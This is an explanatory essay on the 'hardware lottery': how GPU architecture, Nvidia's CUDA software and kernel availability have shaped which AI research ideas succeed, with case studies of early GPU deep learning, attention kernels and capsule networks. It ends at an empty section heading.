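# The hardware lottery: how chips and Nvidia's CUDA software shape which AI research ideas succeed

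## How a neural network runs on a chip

The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" in 2020 for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. In artificial intelligence, the hardware is mostly Nvidia's, and most researchers program it through Nvidia's CUDA software. An idea may do badly in this setting because it is a bad idea, because it needs arithmetic that no chip built for neural networks does well, or because nobody has yet written the software it needs for Nvidia's chips. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of what a chip does when it runs a network.

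### Matrices, CPUs and GPUs

A neural network is a long calculation on tables of numbers. In the most common kind of layer, the network computes each output by multiplying every input by a weight, a number it learned in training, and adding up the products. The layer's weights form one matrix and the inputs for a batch of examples form another, so multiplying the two matrices gives all the outputs. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a case described in Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, needs about 2.1 billion multiplications and as many additions to process 512 examples. Convolutions, the sliding filters used in image networks, are also computed as sums of products. Between these multiplications, the network performs steps that need less computation and process each number separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

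No entry of the product depends on any other, so a chip can compute them in any order or all at once. A CPU, the general-purpose processor in every computer, can compute only a few of them at once. Its designers aim to run a single sequence of instructions (a thread) as fast as possible, and it handles a few tens of threads at a time, according to Nvidia's *Introduction* to its CUDA guide. Much of the silicon goes to caching data and controlling the flow of instructions. CPUs also have instructions that apply one operation to several numbers at once, though only on a small scale. *Machine Learning in Python* (Raschka, Patterson and Nolet, 2020) describes these instructions as the basis of fast numerical libraries.

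A GPU, a processor first built for 3D graphics, devotes more of its transistors to arithmetic than a CPU does. It runs thousands of threads at once, though each is slower than a CPU thread. It also reads memory much faster. One Nvidia module pairs a 72-core CPU with two GPUs. The CPU's memory delivers up to 512 gigabytes per second, while the GPUs' memory delivers a combined 16 terabytes per second, about 31 times as much.

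This parallelism works best on regular calculations. GPU threads run in groups, 32 at a time on Nvidia's chips, and every thread in a group executes the same instruction at the same time, or in lockstep. If a program sends half the group down one branch and half down another, the chip works through both branches in turn, with half the group idle each time. *Toward a Universal GPU Instruction Set Architecture* (Abraham and Okoli, 2026) compares GPUs from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple and finds lockstep groups in all of them. The paper attributes this to physics, because fetching an instruction uses 10 to 100 times as much energy as one arithmetic step, so designers spread each fetch over many threads. An idea whose calculation branches differently for every number is therefore a poor fit for AMD's GPUs as well as Nvidia's.

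Nvidia specialized its GPUs further by adding tensor cores, starting with the Volta generation. An ordinary GPU core works on individual numbers, while a tensor core multiplies small blocks of them, such as 4 × 4, and adds up the results. When Nvidia (2022) announced the H100 GPU, it listed the previous chip, the A100, at 78 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the ordinary cores and 312 trillion on the tensor cores. Its preliminary estimates for the H100 were 120 trillion and 1,000 trillion. By these figures, work that fits into matrix blocks sped up 3.2 times in one generation, while work done on the ordinary cores, such as adding two matrices, sped up 1.5 times.

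### Calculating faster than memory can deliver

Fast arithmetic helps only if the numbers arrive in time from memory outside the processor, and moving them is slow compared with the arithmetic. Nvidia rates a single Rubin GPU, one of its current chips, at 4 petaflops (4,000 trillion operations per second) for 16-bit matrix arithmetic and its memory at 19.2 terabytes per second. At those rates, the chip could do about 208 operations in the time it takes to move one byte.

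Whether a given calculation can use that capacity depends on its *arithmetic intensity*: the number of operations it performs, divided by the number of bytes it moves to and from memory. A GPU can overlap moving data with calculating, so in the simplified model that Nvidia uses, the slower of the two activities sets the running time:

time = the larger of (operations ÷ arithmetic rate) and (bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

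On a Rubin GPU, a matrix calculation with an intensity above 208 is compute-bound, meaning it keeps the arithmetic units busy. Below 208, it is memory-bound, and the units spend part of their time waiting for data. AMD's *Understanding GPU performance* makes the same distinction for AMD chips.

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations, because each of the *n*² entries in the result needs *n* multiplications and about *n* additions. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, so it moves 3*n*² numbers, or 6*n*² bytes if each number is 16 bits (two bytes) long. The intensity is therefore 2*n*³ ÷ 6*n*² = *n*/3 operations per byte, or about 1,365 when *n* is 4,096. Adding the same matrices moves the same number of bytes but takes only one operation per entry, so the intensity is *n*² ÷ 6*n*² = 1/6, or about 0.17 operations per byte.

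| On one Rubin GPU, at peak rates | Multiplying | Adding |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 137 billion | 17 million |
| Bytes moved | 101 million | 101 million |
| Operations per byte | 1,365 | 0.17 |
| Time for the arithmetic | 34 microseconds | 0.13 microseconds |
| Time for the memory traffic | 5.2 microseconds | 5.2 microseconds |

During the addition, the chip's ordinary cores are busy about 2% of the time and its tensor cores do nothing. (The 0.13 microseconds is calculated from Nvidia's figure of 130 trillion operations per second for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.) The multiplication involves 8,192 times as many operations but takes less than seven times as long, so the number of operations is a poor guide to speed. A new method can need a tenth of the arithmetic and still run slower.

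These are best-case numbers. Dabbura (2025), in *Arithmetic Intensity for GEMM*, points out that the formula for multiplication assumes every number crosses from memory only once. If a naive program with no cache fetched a full row and column again for each entry of the result, it would do half an operation per byte, and the same multiplication would take 14 milliseconds, about 400 times as long. Good programs avoid this by tiling, which means loading a small block of each matrix into memory on the chip and using every number in it many times before fetching the next block. Arithmetic intensity therefore depends on the program as well as the mathematics.

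Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte of data moved, also depends on the shapes of the matrices. Nvidia calculates that a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs does 315 operations per byte when it processes 512 examples together, but only 1 when it processes a single example, because the chip then has to fetch about four million weights and use each of them once. A small job may also have too few threads to keep the chip busy. While one group of threads waits, a GPU works on another, and if no other group is ready, it stalls, whatever the arithmetic intensity. Shorter number formats can widen the gap between arithmetic and memory speed. A Rubin GPU calculates over four times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but it can move only twice as many per second, because each is half as long.

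### From a line of PyTorch to the chip

Researchers rarely handle any of this themselves. They use a *framework*, a library such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX that provides the building blocks of neural networks as short commands in the programming language Python. In PyTorch, the multiplication above is one line, `c = a @ b`.

Python is far too slow to do the arithmetic, so the line only calls other software. PyTorch checks the shapes and number formats of the two matrices and, because they are in a GPU's memory, calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic. A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator, a chip built or adapted to speed up neural networks. cuBLAS contains many ready-made kernels and picks one that suits the matrices and the model of GPU. The driver, the software through which the computer controls the GPU, then passes the kernel to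 the chip. In Nvidia's programming model, a kernel starts with many threads, often millions, grouped into blocks. The GPU distributes the blocks among its multiprocessors, which are clusters of cores. An H100, for example, has 132 of them. Each block loads its tiles, feeds them to the tensor cores and writes its part of the result back to memory.

Another route uses a *compiler*, software that turns a description of a computation into instructions for a particular chip. PyTorch's `torch.compile` examines a section of code as a whole and generates new kernels for it, usually in Triton, OpenAI's language for writing GPU programs at a higher level than CUDA. The Triton code is then translated into PTX, Nvidia's intermediate language. Compilers for other languages can also produce PTX, as Nvidia's *The CUDA platform* explains. Nvidia's tools translate the PTX into binary code for the exact GPU.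 This can happen as late as when the program runs, because Nvidia's driver includes a PTX compiler.

CUDA is Nvidia's proprietary platform for programming its GPUs. It consists of a language, a compiler, libraries and tools, and includes cuBLAS and PTX. TPUs are accelerators that Google designed around matrix multiplication. Programs written in JAX, a Google framework, can be compiled for either TPUs or GPUs.

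The quality of a kernel can greatly affect its speed. Abraham and Okoli wrote a tiled CUDA kernel to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 32-bit numbers on a T4, an older Nvidia GPU. It reached 0.72 trillion operations per second, roughly 9% of the speed of the cuBLAS library, which reaches about 8 trillion on the same chip. Their experiment had a different purpose than matching the library, and they left out refinements that production kernels use, such as tiling at several levels and fetching the next block while the current one is still in use. Still, the comparison gives a fair picture of what a newcomer gets from a reasonable first attempt, even for the best-understood operation in the field.

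### When no tuned kernel exists

A new idea often includes an operation for which no library has a kernel. The framework will usually still run it by combining existing kernels. The result is correct, but this adds memory traffic because each kernel reads its input from memory and writes its output back for the next one to read.

The time spent moving data adds up quickly in attention, the step in which a language model scores how relevant each token (a word or piece of a word) is to every other. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the scores form a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the same size as in the worked example, and a model computes dozens of these matrices in parallel in every layer. Some models, including Gemma 2 and Grok-1, also "soft-cap" the scores to keep them from growing too large, by dividing them by a constant, applying a smooth squashing function, and multiplying by the constant again. Run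 as three separate kernels, these steps move the matrix across the memory connection six times. On a Rubin GPU that takes at least 10 microseconds, twice as long as the matrix addition, even though the steps involve very little arithmetic. The scores also take up a lot of memory. With 32 score matrices per text and eight texts in the batch, one layer's scores fill 8.6 gigabytes. At 32,768 tokens per text they would fill about 550 gigabytes, more than the 288 gigabytes a Rubin GPU has.

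The remedy is a *fused* kernel, which performs the whole chain of steps on each block of numbers while the block is still on the chip. FlashAttention, the best-known example, computes attention without writing the full matrix of scores to memory. It made long texts practical, but a researcher with a new variant of attention could no longer test it fairly by writing a few lines of PyTorch. If the variant didn't match an existing fused kernel, it ran slowly or ran out of memory unless the researcher wrote a new kernel. PyTorch's developers called this a "software lottery" in *FlexAttention*.

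They also give ALiBi as an example of an idea that lost out for lack of software. ALiBi tells a model how far apart two tokens are by adding to each score an amount that depends on the distance. GPUs can do this easily, because it is a trivial addition to numbers already on the chip. Yet the AI company MosaicML switched from ALiBi to a rival method called rotary embeddings, and according to the PyTorch developers, it named "lack of kernel support" as the main reason. This suggests that MosaicML chose mainly on software support rather than quality, though one company's explanation of its own choice can't settle whether ALiBi was the better method.

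Writing the missing kernel is a job for a specialist. *Flex Attention* (2024), the paper on PyTorch's solution, reports that efficient fused attention kernels are hard to write and difficult to generate with traditional compiler techniques. With PyTorch's method, the researcher writes a short function that changes a single attention score, and `torch.compile` builds it into a fused attention kernel prepared by experts. This is enough for most known attention variants, and one of them, ALiBi, takes two lines. PyTorch's developers report that the generated kernels run nearly as fast as ones written by hand in Triton. PyTorch has since extended the method to Intel's GPUs, so the same function now works on another maker's chips.

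More than a thousand code repositories have adopted FlexAttention, according to PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4*. But users kept complaining that they eventually reached a limit on its speed, so PyTorch's developers connected it to FlashAttention-4, a newer version of the specialists' kernel.

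## Neural networks before and after GPUs: the case behind Hooker's argument

MosaicML's switch from ALiBi to rotary embeddings may be a small example of the hardware lottery. GPUs handle ALiBi easily, but the term also covers software. In her essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020), then a researcher at Google, uses neural networks as her main example. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the field widely adopted them only after a few groups began training networks on GPUs.

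### The steps of the argument

Hooker begins with how hardware, software and algorithm researchers became separate communities with little reason to talk to each other. The builders of the first computers designed machine and program together, usually for one job, but general-purpose processors ended that practice. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and most companies stopped building special chips for single tasks because they could expect the next ordinary processor to catch up. A new chip also took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, by Hooker's figures, and chip makers guarded their designs closely. People who worked on learning algorithms had no way to influence the hardware and came to treat it as "a sunk cost to work around".

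Hooker explains how ideas succeed with the "Anna Karenina principle", named after Tolstoy's opening line about happy and unhappy families. It holds that an undertaking succeeds only if several things all go right. An algorithm needs a chip that can run it at a tolerable cost and software in which people can write it. If either is missing, the experiment fails and researchers blame the algorithm.

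Hooker's earliest example is Charles Babbage. In 1837 he designed the analytical engine, which in theory could carry out any calculation, but he never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Nobody continued his work after he died in 1871. Engineers rediscovered stored programs and conditional branching about a century later, when they had the electronics to show that they worked.

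Hooker's example of a software lottery is symbolic AI, the attempt to write down knowledge as facts and rules and have a program reason from them. Most AI researchers worked this way from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, and students had to master LISP or Prolog, two programming languages that handle logical expressions well. Neural networks were awkward to write in either. Hooker thinks symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because these languages suited it. That is probably true, but the evidence is weaker than in Babbage's case. AI researchers made LISP for symbolic work, so the language may have been as much a result of the idea's popularity as a cause of it.

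Hooker predicts that specialized chips will leave unusual ideas further behind. Ordinary processors no longer improve as fast as they did, so designers now gain speed by specializing, as Google did with its TPUs. A specialized chip is worth its cost only if the need for it lasts more than about three years, so companies build for operations that commercial models already depend on, above all matrix multiplication. Each new generation then lowers the cost of pursuing mainstream ideas, which widens the gap. Hooker's contemporary example is the capsule network, an unconventional design for recognizing images that ran tolerably on CPUs but badly on GPUs and TPUs. She expected chip makers to close gaps that everyone already recognized, such as poor support for scattered zeros, but worried about ideas that lacked such consensus.

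### Three decades of waiting

Training a neural network usually relies on backpropagation, a procedure that works backward from the network's error to find how much each weight contributed to it, so that the program can adjust them all. Hooker dates its invention to 1963 and its reinventions to 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks followed in 1982, and researchers first trained them with backpropagation in 1989. By her count, another three decades passed before deep networks, those with many layers, had wide acceptance as a promising line of research. (The count is generous, since her own account has GPUs settling the matter around 2012.)

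She blames the CPU for most of the delay. CPUs do little in parallel and fetch data over a single channel, so networks with many layers took too long to train on them. Some researchers argued in a 1980s essay collection, partly on biological grounds, that neural networks would need massive parallelism. Engineers built parallel machines in that decade, but according to Hooker they designed most of them for logic programming, including the Connection Machine of 1985. The few chips made for neural networks died out because each revision needed expensive custom silicon and there were too few buyers to pay for it.

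GPUs had buyers already, because people wanted them for video games. Hooker calls their later use for neural networks a "fluke".

### Old algorithms on new chips

The early GPU papers allow a closer test of this story than the history does, because they compare the same kind of network on CPUs and GPUs. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, worked with deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabeled data one layer at a time. Published examples had a few million weights, and the three Stanford researchers wanted 100 million. They timed the training of single layers on a desktop computer's dual-core CPU, then on an Nvidia GTX 280 graphics card in the same machine. The CPU used a highly optimized matrix library, so the comparison was reasonably fair.

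| Weights in the layer | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8.3 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 times |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 16.2 times |
| 36.9 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 times |
| 45.1 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 times |

Each time is for one million training examples. The gap widens mostly because the CPU slows down. Between the second row and the third, the number of weights grows about ninefold, the GPU's time 7.5-fold and the CPU's 31-fold. This fits Hooker's claim that large matrices overwhelmed the CPU's memory, though Raina and colleagues attribute the larger speedups to the GPU's ability to keep many blocks of threads active at once.

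The 70-fold speedup applied only to large, dense multiplications. When each group of units took input from its own small patch of the image, the work split into many small matrices, and the GPU was only about 10 times faster. On sparse coding, a method that describes each image with a few building blocks, it was 5 to 15 times faster, with the smallest gain where the fewest building blocks were active. So even in 2009, GPUs sped up some methods far more than others. Training time for the full four-layer network fell from several weeks to about a day. The experiments did not test how well the bigger networks performed.

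*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) asked whether plain deep networks of fully connected layers really failed or only needed more training. Most researchers had given up on them for a theoretical reason, which was that the error signal in backpropagation tends to shrink as it passes back through the layers. The paper tested them on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, where convolutional networks and other elaborate methods held the best results. Running this test on a CPU could take months.

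Cireşan and colleagues trained plain neural networks to read handwritten digits on an Nvidia GTX 280, where backpropagation ran 40 times faster than on a CPU. Nvidia had released CUDA in 2007, so they no longer had to disguise their calculations as graphics. Their best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights. After 114 hours of training, it misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The best earlier results, from more complicated methods, were 0.39% and 0.40%. A lead of four digits is too small to show that plain networks were better, but few people had expected them to compete at all. On a CPU, the same training would have taken about six months. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

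The result most people remember came in 2012, on a harder problem than recognizing handwritten digits. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe using two GPUs to train AlexNet, a convolutional network with 60 million weights. The training set had 1.2 million photographs, each belonging to one of 1,000 categories. On the test images from the 2010 ImageNet contest, the network's first guess was wrong 37.5% of the time, and its top five guesses missed the right answer 17.0% of the time. Krizhevsky and colleagues call this "considerably better than the previous state-of-the-art".

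Hooker writes that in 2012 Google needed 16,000 CPU cores to recognize cats, and that a year later another group solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. The first figure is right. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabeled images, using 16,000 cores across 1,000 machines for three days.

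The second figure is too low. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment on three servers, each with two quad-core processors and four Nvidia GTX 680 cards, for a total of 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs. Hooker's numbers seem to describe one of the three servers, with its two processors counted as two cores. The correction hardly weakens her point, since three machines still did the work of a thousand in a similar number of days.

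Hooker cites this experiment to show the power of GPUs, but Coates and colleagues also changed Google's network slightly to suit the chip. In Google's design, each artificial neuron took input from a small window of the image, so most of the weight matrix was zeros and fast routines for dense matrices were no use. Their first GPU code reached 300 billion operations per second on cards capable of more than 1,000 billion. They then grouped neurons into blocks that shared a window, which turned the calculation into many small dense multiplications, and the main kernels reached 700 to 890 billion operations per second.

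Google's result also complicates Hooker's argument because it showed that CPUs could train a network of this size if the owner had a thousand machines. GPUs made this training affordable to more researchers.

### How much credit the chips deserve

Data and methods improved along with chips between 1989 and 2012. AlexNet depended on 1.2 million labeled photographs, a collection nobody had in the 1980s. Krizhevsky and colleagues also credit neurons with a simpler response, which sped up training, and a new technique to stop the network from memorizing its examples. They list these changes beside their "very efficient GPU implementation" without saying how much each one contributed.

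Cireşan and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the hardware, since their learning algorithm was decades old, but the data helped them too. A network with 12 million weights can easily memorize 60,000 images, so before each pass through the training set they rotated and stretched every digit and warped it with a technique from 2003. As a result, the network rarely trained on the same image twice. They give this as the reason that such a large network still worked on new digits.

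It may be impossible to divide the credit between the hardware and the other ingredients. Warped images are useful only to someone with enough computing power to train on a practically endless supply of them, and the warping itself took so long that Cireşan and colleagues moved part of it onto the GPU as well. A million photographs are little use to a researcher whose computer would need years to process them, and a fast chip with 60,000 fixed images would mostly have produced networks that had memorized those images. Removing any one ingredient could have spoiled the result, as the Anna Karenina principle implies, so the hardware doesn't deserve all the credit.

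Two further results limit the hardware explanation. Hooker writes that the number of layers was the key to better networks, and GPUs made deep networks practical to train. But when Cireşan and colleagues trained a network with nine hidden layers, it made more errors (0.44%) than their network with five, which had more weights. Coates and colleagues repeated Google's experiment, then used 16 servers to train a network six times as large, with 11 billion weights, on the same images. The larger network's best face-detecting neuron sorted faces from other pictures with 86.5% accuracy, against 88.2% for the smaller network's. For cats, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 69.4%, where guessing would give 64.7%. Coates and colleagues suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms.

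Rival methods also ran on GPUs. Raina and colleagues mention a 2008 project that used graphics processors to run support vector machines, then a leading alternative to neural networks. Access to the new hardware therefore does not by itself explain why neural networks won. They may have suited it better or had more to gain from extra computation.

### The missing comparison

The GPU papers support one half of Hooker's thesis much better than the other. They show that researchers had underrated a good idea for years because testing it properly took too much computing. But Hooker defines the hardware lottery as an idea winning without being the best. To show that this has happened with neural networks, someone would have to name a rival that would have beaten them on different chips.

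Hooker concedes that this is hard to establish, because there are few data points and it is difficult to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The obvious experiment is to build a chip for the neglected idea and compare it with its rivals again. That means spending tens of millions of dollars and several years on an idea that has not worked so far, then writing the compilers and libraries for the chip.

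Researchers also can't tell from how an idea runs today how well it would run on hardware designed for it, because purpose-built hardware can be enormously faster. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025), a history of joint hardware and software design, gives the example of Anton, a computer built in 2008 solely to simulate molecules, which was 500 times as fast as the ordinary hardware of its day. An idea that runs 50 times too slowly on a GPU might be hopeless, or it might be practical on a chip designed for it.

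A fast chip alone would not make the comparison between a neglected idea and neural networks fair. Once GPUs made neural networks attractive, thousands of people spent years improving them, and the neglected idea would need similar work. The historical record is also skewed. Neural networks seem to have been held back by old hardware, since they succeeded once suitable hardware arrived. There is no such evidence for an idea that never got suitable hardware, or for one that would have failed on any chip.

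The experiments with GPUs and CPUs are therefore the best available evidence. They are useful because researchers happened to get the missing hardware at no cost to themselves, and could then run an old algorithm on a new chip and see the result.

### Whether suiting the hardware is a merit

A critic can accept all of this history and still deny that luck came into it. The best-known argument for this view is by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that can use more computation win in the long run, by a wide margin, because the price of computation keeps falling. Researchers tend to plan as though their computing power will stay fixed, in which case it makes sense to build human knowledge into a program. But much more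 computation becomes available within a few years, and a general method that can use it overtakes one built on human knowledge.

On this view, a method's merit depends largely on how well it turns cheap computation into better results. Neural networks lost while computation was expensive and won when it became cheap, and they deserved to win. Their success shouldn't be called a lottery, because suiting the available hardware was part of their merit.

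The history of machine translation supports both sides. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a translation system that a Google researcher presented in 2005, trained on over a trillion words with more than a thousand processor cores. The system counted short sequences of words, and its accuracy rose by a steady amount each time the training text doubled. Other researchers spent years trying to improve such systems with grammar and meaning, but little of that work survived, so the history up to this point matches Sutton's lesson.

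Yet counting systems later lost to neural networks, even though both could use more computation. One key neural design, in which one part of a network encodes a sentence and another part writes the translation, dated from 1997. Researchers revived it in 2013, when GPUs had become powerful enough. Within two years neural systems swept the annual translation contests, and Google Translate switched over in 2016. Saphra and colleagues describe GPUs as a winning ticket in Hooker's lottery. Sutton's lesson explains why the grammarians lost, but not why the neural design had to wait 16 years. That delay depended on the kind of hardware available as well as the amount.

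The two positions are easier to reconcile if different kinds of computation get cheaper at different rates. Between Nvidia's A100 and its H100, matrix arithmetic sped up far more than work on the ordinary cores. A method that needs the ordinary cores might benefit just as much from extra computation, but the computation it needs is getting cheaper more slowly. Sutton may be right that researchers should rely on whatever computation becomes cheap, but chip designers decide which kind that will be, largely by looking at the methods that are already successful.

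Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind argue against a single hardware standard in an essay for Computer Architecture Today, a blog run by a professional society for chip and computer designers. They first set out the case for one. If everyone uses similar chips, an improvement to a compiler or a kernel helps the whole field, and the gains compound. Researchers who can express a new problem as a series of matrix multiplications can build on decades of other people's work. Ideas also compete on more equal terms, because they all run on the same machines. The sensible policy would then be to make those machines cheaper and easier to get. In his 2025 paper, Yazdanbakhsh counts AlexNet as a case where focusing on what the hardware could do sped up progress.

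The claim about equal terms holds only for ideas that suit the standard. Two ways of arranging matrix multiplications can be compared fairly on a GPU, but a method that needs other operations can't. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe a loop in which chips favor certain algorithms, those algorithms become dominant, and companies build still more specialized chips for them. Other kinds of hardware go unused because they lack software, and nobody writes the software because there are no users. They call this a monoculture, which is efficient but vulnerable to problems that the dominant approach can't handle.

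How worrying this is depends on whether the current approach is close to a limit. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg note that doubling the computation behind a language model lowers its prediction error by only a few percent. By contrast, they credit k-d trees, a way of organizing data for quick searches, with a speedup comparable to the 30,000-fold gain in hardware from the 1980s to 2020. Hooker made a similar case in 2020 with two versions of an image network. The second had almost twice as many weights, but its accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 80%. Neither comparison has proved a good guide to what larger models can do. Small, regular reductions in error have added up to very large gains in ability, and companies still find it worthwhile to pay for more computation. The monoculture argument is stronger as a reason to develop alternatives in case they are needed, because nobody can show that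 matrix multiplication is enough for every part of intelligence, and a field that has built nothing else would need years to change course.

Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg would guard against that risk by making the dominant chips more flexible instead of funding many exotic ones. They note that the GPU itself succeeded this way. Nvidia made its graphics chips programmable enough for scientific work years before AlexNet gave the company a much larger market. The added flexibility would make chips somewhat less efficient on today's models, which a chip maker's current customers would notice at once.

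Hooker favors work on software over new chips, at least in the short term, because she expects new chips to stay expensive. She recommends programming languages that let researchers describe a calculation without tying it to one chip, and tools that automatically tune a program for the hardware it runs on. PyTorch's FlexAttention later did something similar for variants of attention. She also warns that as such tools improve, researchers need to know less about the hardware, which makes it harder for them to notice when it affects their choices.

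## Capsule networks: an idea that existing kernels did not fit

Hooker's contemporary example is the capsule network, an unconventional image-recognition design. It allows a more direct test of her argument than the history of neural networks does, because researchers have measured how slowly capsules run, made them faster in several ways, and separately checked whether the central idea improves accuracy at all.

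### Routing by agreement

A convolutional network searches for the same small features all over an image. Between layers it often applies max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch and so discards the feature's exact position. Such a network can detect two eyes, a nose and a mouth without detecting whether they are arranged like a face. It also tends to fail on objects seen from angles missing from its training images.

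In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), Sabour, Frosst and Hinton proposed replacing single neurons with capsules, small groups of neurons that together output a vector (a list of numbers). The vector's length represents the probability that an object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and tilt. The capsule for a whole object should become active only when the capsules for its parts give matching predictions of the object's position and orientation.

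Their network for handwritten digits has 1,152 low-level capsules that output 8 numbers each, and ten high-level capsules, one per digit, that output 16. "Routing by agreement" connects the two layers:

1. Each low-level capsule *i* predicts the output of each digit capsule *j*. It does this by multiplying its own output by a learned matrix *W*ᵢⱼ. These predictions are the "votes", and every image produces 11,520 of them, each from a different 16 × 8 matrix.
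2. Each low-level capsule divides its influence among the ten digits, using coefficients *c*ᵢⱼ that add up to 1. At first every digit gets a tenth.
3. Each digit capsule adds up its votes, weighted by the coefficients. A "squashing" function then shortens the sum without changing its direction, so that a vector of length *L* ends up with length *L*² ÷ (1 + *L*²). A length of 0.1 becomes about 0.01, and a length of 10 becomes 0.99.
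4. The network measures how well each vote agrees with the digit capsule's output by taking their dot product, and adds the result to a running score *b*ᵢⱼ. New coefficients follow from the scores: *c*ᵢⱼ = exp(*b*ᵢⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(*b*ᵢₖ). If a capsule scores 1 for the digit 7 and 0 for the other nine, the share of its influence going to 7 rises from 10% to 23%.
5. The network goes back to step 3 with the new coefficients, usually for three rounds in total.

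On the MNIST digits, this network had an error rate of 0.25%, against 0.39% for a convolutional network with four times as many weights. On pairs of heavily overlapping digits, the rates were 5.2% and 8.1%. Sabour and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on digits that were shifted but never deliberately rotated or stretched, then tested them on distorted digits. The capsule network got 79% right and the convolutional network 66%.

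### Where the time goes

Libraries can treat an ordinary convolution as one big matrix multiplication. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) points out that a convolution on capsules consists of many small matrix multiplications, and that most programmers implemented it by calling the ordinary convolution kernel repeatedly. Chen and colleagues rearranged the data so that an existing CUDA routine could do the small multiplications in one batch. This cut the time for the forward and backward passes through a five-layer capsule network on an Nvidia Titan X from 2.22 seconds to 0.51, so software had caused much of the delay.

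Routing is harder to run efficiently on a GPU. For a batch of 100 images, the votes contain 18.4 million numbers, or 74 megabytes at 32 bits each. Every round reads them once to form the weighted sums and again to measure agreement. Forming the sums takes one multiplication and one addition per number, or half an operation per byte, which is far too little to keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy.

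Zhang, Wang and colleagues timed 12 capsule networks in PyTorch and found that routing took 75% of the running time on average (*Enabling Highly Efficient Capsule Networks Processing Through A PIM-Based Architecture Design*, 2019). During routing on an Nvidia P100, the arithmetic units were busy 39% of the time and the units that load and store data 86%. Waiting for memory caused 45% of the stalls. Another 34% came from threads waiting for each other, because the chip has to combine many capsules' votes before it can continue. None of the GPUs they compared had more than 16 megabytes of on-chip storage, which was too little to keep the votes on the chip between rounds, and they doubted that software alone could fix this.

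Nair and Jiang at Princeton tried the software route anyway. Their paper *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* used a Facebook tool that turns a mathematical formula into a CUDA kernel and then searches for a fast version. They applied it to the operations that standard libraries seemed to serve badly:

| Operation (forward pass) | Speed of the generated kernel, relative to PyTorch |
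|---|---|
| Capsule convolution | none: the search hung |
| Computing the votes | 0.5 times |
| Weighted sum of the votes | 5.0 times |
| Updating the agreement scores | 4.3 times |
| Squashing, combined with reordering the data | 6.7 times |

The big gains came from fusing steps that PyTorch ran as separate kernels. But training also needs a backward pass, and with that included, the kernel the tool generated for the weighted sum took eight times as long as PyTorch's version. Nair and Jiang made training 2.2 times as fast, but entirely by rewriting ordinary PyTorch code, for example by replacing eight separate convolutions with one large one. The popular public implementation they started from was inefficient, so a researcher who tried capsules in 2018 could easily have blamed the chip for delays that came from the code.

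### From the chip to the programming language

Two Google researchers, Barham and Isard (2019), met the same obstacles while working on capsules. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, they argue that a chain of reasonable decisions makes unusual research slow. Accelerators are hard to program well, so compiler and library engineers focus on a few large kernels. Framework developers then build around those kernels, and researchers write their models as a series of calls to them.

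The fixed kernels also limit the programming language. Barham and Isard want researchers to be able to refer to the dimensions of a table of numbers by name ("height", "channel") instead of by position. But a kernel requires its data in a fixed order, so a language that left the order open would have no efficient kernels to use. Few people build more flexible compilers, because no popular language needs them, and without those compilers, few people design such languages.

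According to Adrian Colyer's summary of *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, the compilers that could generate new kernels in 2019 handled only small pieces of code and often produced slow results. Even for an ordinary two-dimensional convolution, an hour's search produced a kernel 8 times slower than it should have been. The best way to run convolutional capsules in TensorFlow or PyTorch was to build them from the framework's existing operations. This meant copying, rearranging and writing to memory about a hundred times as much data as the calculation required.

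However, after about 17 minutes, an automatic search with Tensor Comprehensions found a kernel that beat a hand-tuned CUDA version. Hand-written code may be easier to beat for an unfamiliar operation than for an ordinary convolution, which specialists have tuned for years. So compilers could already match a human expert on some new operations, but the search took time. Seventeen minutes is tolerable for one kernel, but a model with 30 unusual kernels would need more than eight hours. Tensor Comprehensions also tuned each kernel for particular data sizes, so changing the size of a layer could mean searching again.

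Capsule networks also ran badly on Google's TPUs, because Google and Nvidia had both built their chips and software around the same few operations. Capsule networks are therefore weak evidence about CUDA in particular.

### Whether speed was the reason capsules lost

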